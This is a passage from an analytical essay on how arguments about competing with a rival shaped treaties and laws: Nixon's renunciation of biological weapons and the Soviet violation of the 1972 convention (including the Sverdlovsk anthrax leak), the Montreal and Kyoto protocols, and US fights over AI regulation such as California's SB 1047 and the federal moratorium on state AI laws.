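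A treaty sold as an advantage over a rival is also vulnerable to the rival's later actions. In 1979 Carter signed the successor to the 1972 missile agreement, and he came close to winning enough Senate support through higher defence spending. Then a series of crises, ending with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, convinced many Americans that no such deal was safe. Carter could no longer offer senators enough to secure ratification, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

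## Biological weapons: a treaty signed and secretly broken

In November 1969, with the arms race still under way, President Nixon gave up biological weapons, which use germs or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. He asked Moscow for nothing in return, although the Soviets could make these weapons too. Twenty years earlier, Truman had refused to do the same with the hydrogen bomb because the Soviets could build one, though most of his scientific advisers had wanted him to. In 1972 the Soviets signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and for the next two decades they secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

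### Why Nixon gave up the weapons

The United States had stockpiled lethal germs, germs that would only make people ill, and crop diseases. In a summary for a meeting on 30 October 1969, the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, found little reason to keep them. A small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could predict the effects or confine them to the target. The weapons were also poorly suited to retaliation, because it would take time to detect an attack, strike back and wait for the disease to spread. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably make them redundant. Germs that only made people ill might help against a poorly equipped enemy that could not hit back, but only if the United States used them first.

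The staff knew very little about what the Soviets had. They admitted that almost any industrial country could make biological weapons, and called Soviet use alongside nuclear weapons a "credible but tenuous threat". But they saw that an American stockpile would not protect against a secret germ attack, whereas public health measures and perhaps better warning devices might. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported limiting the programme to defensive research. This was also the only option that would let the United States support a treaty Britain had drafted.

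Nixon's order, the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, renounced all methods of biological warfare but allowed research into "offensive aspects" where defence required it. The same day, he moved to ratify the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 ban on using poison gas and germs in war. He said this would strengthen America's case for international limits on such weapons (*Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969).

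Those limits would help the United States more than most countries. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, secret American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale, and officials may have feared that hostile poorer countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Nixon could discourage these countries from trying by dismissing the weapons as useless. He also faced heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam. The renunciation therefore served American interests even if the Soviets did not follow. This argument was easier to make than it had been for the hydrogen bomb, because most of the government did not want germ weapons.

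### A ban without inspectors

The Soviet Union at first opposed Britain's draft treaty, which dealt with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, but it changed its position in 1971 and then settled the final text with the United States. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Satellites that could count missile silos could not tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine plant. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It prohibits countries from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons.

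The treaty at first required little new of the United States, because Nixon had already ordered nearly everything in it. The Americans destroyed their stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. To comply, the Soviet Union would have had to close a programme it had begun in 1928. Instead, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, so the Soviet government had no intention of complying when it signed the treaty a few months later.

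Soviet scientists were to use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier, hardier and more resistant to antibiotics and vaccines. Much of the work took place within Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian biotechnology organisation that secretly reported to the military. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the whole programme, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were ready for war, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. By 1990 the Soviets had tested 13 agents and their delivery systems, although their stockpiles still contained only older strains that had not been genetically modified.

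Despite its size, the Soviet programme could not threaten most of the United States, because its sprays and small bombs were designed for aircraft that could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports that the Soviets had also put germs on long-range missiles, and concluded that the targets would have been Europe and China.

### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

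In April and May 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city east of the Ural Mountains. American agencies suspected that a military laboratory there, Compound 19, had released the bacteria into the air. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988, Soviet doctors reported 96 cases and 64 deaths to American audiences.

The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the CIA in 1980 on the outbreak, recalled in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* that the meat story had seemed plausible. Textbooks gave anthrax an incubation period of five to seven days, but people had kept falling ill for six weeks, which seemed to fit bad meat in refrigerators better than a passing cloud of spores.

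Meselson got permission to investigate in the city only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so his team worked from a government compensation list, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with families. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. The team could work out where 66 of these 77 people had probably been during the day in the first week of April, and placed 60 of them in a narrow strip that ran four kilometres south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

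The wind blew along that line for most of Monday 2 April and seldom did so again that month. Five army reservists who later died had first attended classes in the area on the same day. The team concluded that the bacteria had escaped from Compound 19 that day. Experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks, which explained the late cases. The escape may have involved less than a gram of spores. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites higher estimates of the death toll, about 105 from witnesses and as high as a thousand in one article, but the lost records make these hard to check.

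The study proved where the anthrax came from but not what the laboratory was doing with it, and officials there claimed they had been working on a vaccine. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the institute's main job was to mass-produce germs for weapons. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

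Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region when the accident happened in 1979. In May 1992, as president of Russia, he was quoted as saying of the deaths there that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". That year he also admitted publicly that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the treaty. This admission came thirteen years after the accident, and defections did more to bring it about than the deaths did. One senior scientist had fled to Britain in 1989, and others followed.

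### Did Moscow think Washington was cheating?

Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, interviewed many of its former scientists. KGB officers had briefed all those who had worked in secret laboratories, telling them that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism.

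The claim was still true in August 1967, when a top-secret Soviet decree reviewed the American programme and called for corresponding preparations. By 1972 the claim was false, but a suspicious official could still find reasons to believe it. Nixon's order allowed some research into offensive methods. In 1970 an American army journal led with an article about weapons that might harm only certain ethnic groups. Zilinskas points out that such an article in a Soviet journal would almost always have meant official approval, so Soviet officers probably assumed the American article had it too.

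In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres. He complained that the visit was superficial. An empty laboratory could not disprove the Soviet theory that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies. Groves had reasoned similarly about the German bomb.

American agents had made matters worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the offensive programme was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA discovered this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by mid-year, but the damage remained. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*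 (2012) suggests that nobody would have believed a retraction.

The two historians have described the effect differently over time. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises their 2012 book as calling the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a passage saying that it may have led to a massive expansion of work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that his interviews with former officials and scientists had convinced him that the operation did not affect the decision to violate the treaty, and that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention it. Those papers begin about 15 years after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence. The operation could have strengthened the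 case for expansion, but nobody has shown that it changed the outcome.

### The people who needed an American threat

The race claim was certainly useful to people who wanted the programme to grow. In the late 1960s the programme was making so little progress that the military considered closing it, according to Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist. Like most of Nixon's officials, some in the Soviet defence ministry thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the programme since the 1950s, needed an argument to answer them.

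Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, needed money for biology. The government had banned modern genetics for decades in favour of the false theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin and Khrushchev supported, and Soviet science had fallen far behind. According to a defector, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 that genetic engineering for weapons was vital to national defence. He and his colleagues told the leadership that the Americans were doing similar work. He reportedly remarked that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists interviewed agreed that he had the most influence in winning the leadership's support. Several said he had little interest in the weapons themselves.

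Secrecy protected these arguments from challenge. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officers must have known the Americans had stopped, but they did not have to tell the officials who made the decision. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons. Rival forecasts and satellite photographs had helped to correct the American error about the missile gap. But very few Soviet officials knew the biological programme existed, and those who did had little means of checking what the Americans were doing.

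### Would inspectors have stopped it?

Another explanation is that Moscow cheated because it expected not to be caught. Zilinskas lists the good chance of keeping the programme secret as one of six factors behind the decision. Soviet conduct under other treaties supports this. The Soviets distrusted the Americans just as much when they signed the test ban and the missile agreements, but they kept the ban on atmospheric tests, which others could detect. They did break the missile agreements by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, but satellites exposed it. Cheating on the biological treaty, by contrast, brought no penalty for almost two decades.

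The lack of inspection made cheating possible, but it does not explain why the Soviets wanted the weapons. The United States faced no inspectors either, and it had closed its programme before there was a treaty. Inspectors might also have failed to detect the cheating, since a plant that makes anthrax vaccine can look much like one that makes anthrax weapons, and the Soviets might have refused to sign a treaty with strict inspection. The main benefit of such a treaty might have been to let Soviet inspectors visit American laboratories whenever they chose, which would have made the KGB's story harder to sustain.

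The Soviets also had their own reasons for the programme. They started it when no other country had one and the United States was not an enemy. They expanded it soon after fighting China along their shared border, and many of the scientists interviewed thought China was the intended target. Brezhnev, who was pursuing better relations with Washington, may have wanted to reassure hardliners that he was still building up Soviet strength.

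The programme then outlasted the Cold War rivalry that its supporters had used to justify it. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close it. Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the party leadership, had reported to him on biological weapons in a memo of 15 May 1990, now published by the National Security Archive. Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992 but left the same officers in charge. Russia agreed that September to let American and British visitors into its military laboratories, then dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996. The laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote twenty years later, and Vladimir Putin's government had gone back to claiming that the Soviet programme was purely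 defensive.

The evidence best supports the programme's own interests and the ease of hiding it as explanations for the Soviet violation. A false belief about the Americans probably helped Smirnov and Ovchinnikov persuade others, and it helped keep scientists at work. It is unknown whether Brezhnev and his generals shared that belief, because the Soviet files on the decision remain secret and the scientists who later talked to historians were not senior enough to have seen them.

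## Ozone and climate: national interest with and without a rival

In arms control, a country's interests are hard to separate from its fear of a rival, because the rival is usually the reason for having the weapons. Two environmental treaties allow a clearer comparison. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited emissions of greenhouse gases, which warm the climate. The United States led the campaign for the Montreal Protocol but never ratified Kyoto. American officials appealed to national interest in both cases, but in the Kyoto debate, unlike the Montreal one, they mainly argued that other countries would profit from American restraint.

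### What Americans expected from the ozone treaty

The main chemicals at issue were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which breaks down ozone. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. American demand for aerosol sprays soon fell by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. The European Community refused to follow. Talks on international limits made little progress until 1985, when British scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

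In May 1987 a committee of President Reagan's cabinet reviewed the American position, using papers now in the Reagan Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987). The president's economic advisers estimated that freezing CFC use and then cutting it by 20 percent would prevent about 993,000 skin cancer deaths among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. They put the cost at no more than $13 billion and the benefits at about 100 times the cost. They underestimated the benefits by leaving out eye disease and crop damage, but they also assumed that nobody would respond by spending less time in the sun, which raised the estimate.

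The officials were also thinking about foreign competitors. After a lawsuit by environmentalists, a court had ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to issue a proposed decision by December on whether to restrict CFCs further. The United States used only 27 percent of the world's CFCs, so acting alone would do little for the ozone layer in the long run. It would also put American companies at a disadvantage, which the cabinet papers list as an important reason for seeking a treaty.

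In Montreal that September, governments agreed to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes this as a compromise between the Americans, who had proposed a 95 percent cut, and the Europeans, who had wanted only a freeze. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in 1988.

### DuPont and its European competitors

The American company DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, with nearly a quarter of global capacity. It had fought regulation in the 1970s and lost. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont and other American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while European companies such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) went on selling CFCs for sprays. American factories had spare capacity, and their CFC prices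 did not rise in real terms for more than a decade.

DuPont had identified possible substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s, but it stopped funding the research in the early 1980s because customers would not switch to more expensive chemicals while CFCs were on sale. A worldwide limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes. They would probably sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, and few companies had the skill and money to make them. Buyers would tolerate the higher price because the coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for worldwide limits, citing "significant trade and economic equity questions" and complaining that companies had no market or regulatory incentive to bring substitutes into use.

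DuPont had motives besides profit. Its own scientists had calculated that continued growth in CFC production would damage the ozone layer, and its managers thought strict American rules were coming anyway. The company wanted 20 to 30 years to make the change, while the EPA wanted it done in ten. It did not decide to stop making CFCs altogether until March 1988. By then Congress was considering a law stricter than the treaty, and three senators had recently written to the company about its CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

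European officials and producers suspected that the Americans wanted a treaty because they had secretly developed substitutes for CFCs. The suspicion was mostly wrong, since DuPont had published its findings in 1980 and then let the work lapse. The British government, which depended on ICI's exports for foreign currency, opposed deep cuts. Competition between chemical companies therefore made the Americans more eager for a common rule and the British more wary of one. By 1990 ICI had seen that it could make money from substitutes too, and the European Community was pressing for an end to CFCs by 2000.

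### What it cost to stay out

A country that refused to sign could have hoped to attract the factories that other countries were closing. The negotiators tried to prevent this with trade rules, set out in UNEP's *Article 4*. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They would later ban imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them. They also had to discourage, and stop subsidising, exports of CFC technology to non-members. A country that obeyed the limits without signing could escape the import bans.

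Each new member made staying out more costly by closing another market to non-members. Members later banned CFC exports to non-members as well, so a country without its own factories could lose its supply. They also extended the trade restrictions to countries that accepted the original treaty but rejected its later additions. Under the current text, as published by UNEP, a country that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical.

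Poorer countries had less to gain, since skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin. India and China also pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced more than 90 percent of its CFCs. The treaty let developing countries increase their use up to a set level for ten years before making cuts. India and China still stayed out until richer governments agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help pay for the change. Sunstein puts the initial fund at $400 million. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The import ban had also started in 1990, so it is hard to say how much they were persuaded by the money and how much by the loss of trade.

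### The vote of 95 to 0

On 25 July 1997, five months before the climate conference in Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for *S. Res. 98* (1997), a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. Under the resolution, which had no legal force, the United States should not sign an agreement that imposed new limits on rich countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". The United States should also not sign any agreement that would seriously harm its economy.

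Senators feared that a one-sided treaty would drive companies abroad. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Byrd objected to rules that would leave developing countries free to pollute and to "siphon off American industries". Hagel quoted a draft study for the Energy Department, which found that limits on six heavy industries would mainly shift output, jobs and emissions to countries outside the treaty. Wendell Ford of Kentucky called the treaty "a massive foreign aid package paid for with American jobs". Senators repeatedly mentioned Mexico, India and South Korea, but China was their main example.

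The senators were right about China's emissions, and even underestimated how fast they would grow. Hagel expected China to overtake the United States as the largest emitter by 2015, but it did so in about 2006. The claims about jobs were much less certain. Ford spoke of losing 600,000 jobs a year, the main American trade union federation spoke of losing 1.25 to 1.5 million in total, and an article that Hagel put in the record gave a figure of 250,000.

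China and other developing countries had their own reason for distrust. Industrial countries had accepted voluntary emissions goals at the Rio summit in 1992, but Byrd admitted that most of them, including the United States, had failed to take the steps needed. The average American was still emitting several times as much carbon dioxide as the average Chinese. Developing countries therefore wanted to see rich countries make cuts before accepting limits of their own, while the Senate wanted all countries to start together.

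The Kyoto Protocol failed the Senate's first condition because it set no emissions limits for developing countries. It would have required the United States to cut its emissions to 7 percent below their 1990 level by 2008–2012. President Bill Clinton's administration signed it in 1998 but promised not to seek ratification without "meaningful participation" by developing countries. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the protocol because it exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India, and would harm the economy. He cited the Senate's 95–0 vote as its judgment on Kyoto, but the senators had voted before the protocol existed, and neither president submitted it to them.

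### Did the costs decide it?

Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that the United States treated the ozone and Kyoto agreements differently because it expected a large gain from the first and a loss from the second. He compares an EPA estimate for ozone with one for Kyoto based on the work of economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The ozone figures are in billions of 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in billions of 1990 dollars.

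| Expected effect on the United States | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| US alone does what Montreal requires | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| US alone does what Kyoto requires | 0 | 325 | −325 |

Even if these numbers are right, cost alone cannot explain the choice. Kyoto looked about 15 times as expensive as Montreal, but its benefits looked about 300 times smaller, partly because the treaty did not cover China and other fast-growing countries. By the estimate Sunstein uses, Kyoto would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. On ozone, more than 60 percent of the expected American gain depended on other countries taking part. A calculation of costs and benefits therefore already includes what rivals do, and the complaint that China was exempt was partly a complaint that the treaty would achieve little.

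Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, rejects Sunstein's account. A US government official from 1992 to 2001, he recalls that no commonly accepted estimate of costs and benefits did much to shape policy on Kyoto, and he thinks the dangers of climate change were too uncertain for such estimates to mean much. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation, the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry, its dislike of international law, and a Senate that rarely approved environmental treaties. The Senate had not approved the Law of the Sea convention, for example, although Clinton, Bush, industry and the security establishment all supported it. The quotation in the paper's title is Bush's reported answer when one of Magraw's staff asked him why he would not sign Kyoto.

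The dates support Magraw on one point, since Nordhaus and Boyer's book appeared in 2000, three years after the Senate vote. In July 1997 nobody knew what cuts the treaty would require, and Janet Yellen, who chaired Clinton's economic advisers, had just told Congress that the administration's attempt to model the costs had failed. Sunstein allows for this by arguing that senators had a rough sense that Kyoto was a bad bargain. His argument is plausible and, unlike Magraw's complaints about Bush, can explain why about 45 Democrats voted with Hagel.

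Estimates alone did not settle the ozone question either. The State Department had made cuts of up to 95 percent its goal in November 1986, six months before the economic advisers reported, so the advisers' figures helped defend an existing policy. If the United States had strictly followed the EPA's table, it would have cut CFCs without waiting for other countries. It did this for spray cans, but the White House then wanted a treaty so that American companies would not bear further rules alone.

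American senators might still have rejected Kyoto if China had joined. John Kerry, who voted for the resolution, noted that some of its supporters wanted no treaty at all. Byrd accepted that humans were probably warming the climate and wanted every large emitter to start cutting. Hagel doubted the science and also opposed emissions trading, which would have let American companies meet their targets more cheaply by paying for cuts elsewhere. The complaint about China allowed both men to support the same text. China did make a climate pledge under the Paris Agreement of 2015, but President Donald Trump still withdrew the United States, objecting that China could increase its emissions for years.

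The Montreal Protocol would also have failed a strict reading of the Senate's first condition, because it gave developing countries ten extra years. The Senate approved it anyway in 1988. Those countries used few CFCs, their exemption had an end date, and the trade rules gave companies little reason to move to a country outside the treaty. Kyoto had no such trade rules, and writing them would have been much harder, since companies burn fossil fuels to make almost everything.

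The two cases suggest that national interest supports a limit when staying out harms the country or company that does so. A country outside the Montreal Protocol lost trade and, if it was large, measurably damaged its own people's health. A country outside Kyoto kept its cheap energy, could hope to gain factories, and spread the damage from its emissions across the world and the next century. Making the cuts cheaper would not have changed this. Orszag and Dinan (2008), replying to Sunstein, thought a global tax or trading scheme would lower the total cost but was much less likely to change which countries benefited. Two treaties are a small sample, as Sunstein says of his own comparison, and ozone was an unusually easy problem because only a few companies made the chemicals.

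### How well countries kept their promises

Sunstein expected many countries to miss their Kyoto targets, but a 2016 study by Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found that all 36 countries that took part fully had complied by 2012, although nine had to use credits for cuts made elsewhere. Many of the targets were easy to meet. Russia only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and they had fallen 30 percent below that before it signed because its economy had collapsed. Canada, whose emissions were far above its demanding target, withdrew in 2011 and faced no penalty. Its environment minister said that a treaty without the United States and China could not work.

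The Montreal Protocol's record is much stronger. Every country has joined, and use of CFCs has almost ended. Some of this would have happened anyway, since many countries cut CFCs earlier and further than the treaty required. Sunstein replies that the prospect of a treaty may have encouraged the early cuts, and that the Europeans were still asking for only a freeze in 1987. DuPont's conduct supports him, because the company did not expect to sell substitutes without a worldwide limit.

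The worst known breach involved CFC-11, a chemical once common in insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no new production since 2006, and even developing countries were supposed to have stopped by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, a US government scientist, and colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling much more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei. There were too few monitoring stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

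Chinese foam makers told undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. The Chinese government disputed the scale of the problem, but it inspected foam factories and closed illegal producers. By 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to roughly their level before the rise. Nothing suggests that the government ordered the cheating or stood to gain much from it. The foam makers did gain, and the treaty's trade bans did not apply to them because China was a member. They had little to lose until scientists abroad detected the gas and the government began to enforce the ban.

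## American AI laws, lobbying and public opinion

Like the Kyoto Protocol, a domestic AI law limits the United States but not China, so arguments about the AI race should be especially persuasive against it. Domestic laws also matter for treaties, because the United States can keep a promise about AI only if it can make its own companies obey. Since 2018, companies and politicians have cited Chinese competition as a reason to reject privacy rules, safety rules and state AI laws. They have often succeeded, but competition with China was rarely the only reason.

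### Facebook and face recognition

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which new laws would help and which would not. According to CNN's transcript, *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018), Zuckerberg was willing to consider rules that made companies explain simply what they did with data and gave people control over what they shared. He was more guarded about face recognition, saying that companies should ask for special consent but that American firms still had to be able to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that he had also prepared to tell senators that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese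 companies.

He was right about the competitors. VentureBeat reported that week that SenseTime, a Chinese face recognition company, had just become the world's most valuable AI start-up, at $3 billion. Its rival Megvii had beaten Google, Facebook and Microsoft in a computer vision contest the year before. But both companies worked with the Chinese government, which had built a face database of its 1.3 billion citizens. A consent rule for Facebook users would not have changed that advantage.

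Congress passed no general privacy law in the years that followed. The main obstacles were disputes over whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals could sue. Illinois already let people sue over face recognition, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. In 2021 the company shut down the face recognition system on its social network.

### California's two safety bills

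California came close to regulating frontier AI in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, with oversight from a new state board. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener argued that the bill asked companies to formalise safety evaluations they had already publicly promised. If so, its main effect would have been to make it harder for companies to abandon those promises.

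The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Other opponents said much less about China. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) mentioned the country once and argued mainly that national security was a matter for the federal government and that companies might leave California. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto without mentioning China, and worried instead about small businesses and open-source software. Supporters with national security credentials included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence.

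Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He did not mention China or any other rival. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might be justified. He also noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He may have had reasons he left out of the message, and Nancy Pelosi and other Californian members of Congress had urged him to reject the bill. But fear that companies would move to Texas would explain his decision just as well as fear that China would win an AI race.

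Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish safety policies, report serious incidents to the state and protect employee whistleblowers. It left out SB 1047's board and broad duty to prevent harm. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had helped to soften SB 1047 without formally supporting it. The company endorsed SB 53.

The governor, the sponsor and the industry were the same in both years, but talk of an AI race had grown much louder by the second. DeepSeek alarmed Washington in January 2025, and the White House announced its race for dominance in July. If race talk had decided the outcome, the second bill should have been harder to pass. But the limit itself had changed, and companies that already published safety policies had less reason to fight it. Newsom may also have wanted to defend California's right to make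 such laws, because Washington had just tried to take it away.

### OpenAI's offer to the White House

OpenAI relied much more heavily on the argument about competition with China when it wrote to the Trump administration. In March 2025 it sent the White House its proposals for the coming AI Action Plan (OpenAI, 2025), which opened with a quotation from Donald Trump's order on AI dominance. The proposals mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and in support of every policy OpenAI wanted, including more data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. The letter to Wiener was shorter and dealt with a single bill, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. Still, OpenAI plainly thought the argument would help it more in Washington than in Sacramento.

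The company also proposed that AI developers who voluntarily let the federal government review their models receive legal protection in return, including exemption from binding state rules on the security of frontier models. Chris Lehane, who signed the submission, told reporters that escaping the state rules should be part of the incentive, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Google also asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

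OpenAI was mostly giving the administration more reasons to do what it already meant to do. Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day in office, seven weeks before OpenAI wrote. Several of his AI advisers came from technology companies and investment firms, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had each given $1 million to his inauguration fund. These ties show that the industry had access, but not that it bought the policy.

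### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Congress had passed very few AI rules, so most of those in force were state laws. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, led the effort to keep the moratorium in the Senate's version of the bill. He rewrote it to satisfy the rules for budget bills and tied it to federal money for internet access.

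The moratorium's supporters repeatedly appealed to the race. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes a trade group leader who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", a lobbyist who said that state-by-state rules would only slow the country down, and advertisements that warned against letting China get the upper hand. When Cruz announced a hearing that May, he said that America should beat China by innovating faster, without "European-style regulations".

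On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Republicans objected that their own states had useful AI laws and that the ban put popular internet grants at risk, Axios (2025) reported. Tennessee, for example, had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a weaker version of the ban with Cruz but then abandoned it and proposed removing the ban. Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators also opposed it. PBS noted that Cruz did not mention these officials when he explained the defeat, though he listed China among those who had "hated the moratorium".

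The 99-1 margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban. Once the ban was certain to lose, even Cruz voted to remove it, and the only senator who didn't, Thom Tillis, opposed the whole budget bill. That bill then passed by a single vote, according to Inside Privacy, so a few unhappy Republicans had unusual power over what was in it. The result still shows that senators who wanted to beat China did not feel obliged to accept the ban as a way to do it. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who proposed the removal with Blackburn, cited the same goal in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, saying that removing the ban would allow work on a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership".

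### Presidential orders

Supporters of the ban kept pushing for it after the vote. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told StateScoop that America was in a global race with countries pursuing "coordinated national strategies to dominate AI". Late in 2025, Republican leaders looked for another bill to attach the ban to, but failed to get it through Congress. That December, Trump acted without Congress and ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to identify the most burdensome laws and threatened to withhold some internet funding from states that kept them. He justified this by saying that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI.

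The companies' wish for one set of rules explains this order at least as well as competition with China does. Fifty different state laws would be a nuisance to them even if no other country had an AI industry. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on the courts and on how badly each state needs the federal money.

In June 2026 Trump issued an order on voluntary testing of AI models, much as OpenAI had suggested fifteen months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic had been letting federal experts examine their models since 2024, so a voluntary scheme changed little for them. By September the companies were divided over whether to slow down, and Trump was still invoking the AI race. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he wrote that month, in a post quoted in Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026).

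Those who appealed to the AI race got the outcome they wanted in Newsom's 2024 veto and the two presidential orders, but lost the Senate vote and the fight over SB 53. The race argument may not have persuaded Newsom, who gave other reasons for his veto. It was most successful with a president who already agreed with it and least successful in the Senate, which has many China hawks but whose members also answer to governors, musicians and parents.

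### Who spreads the claim

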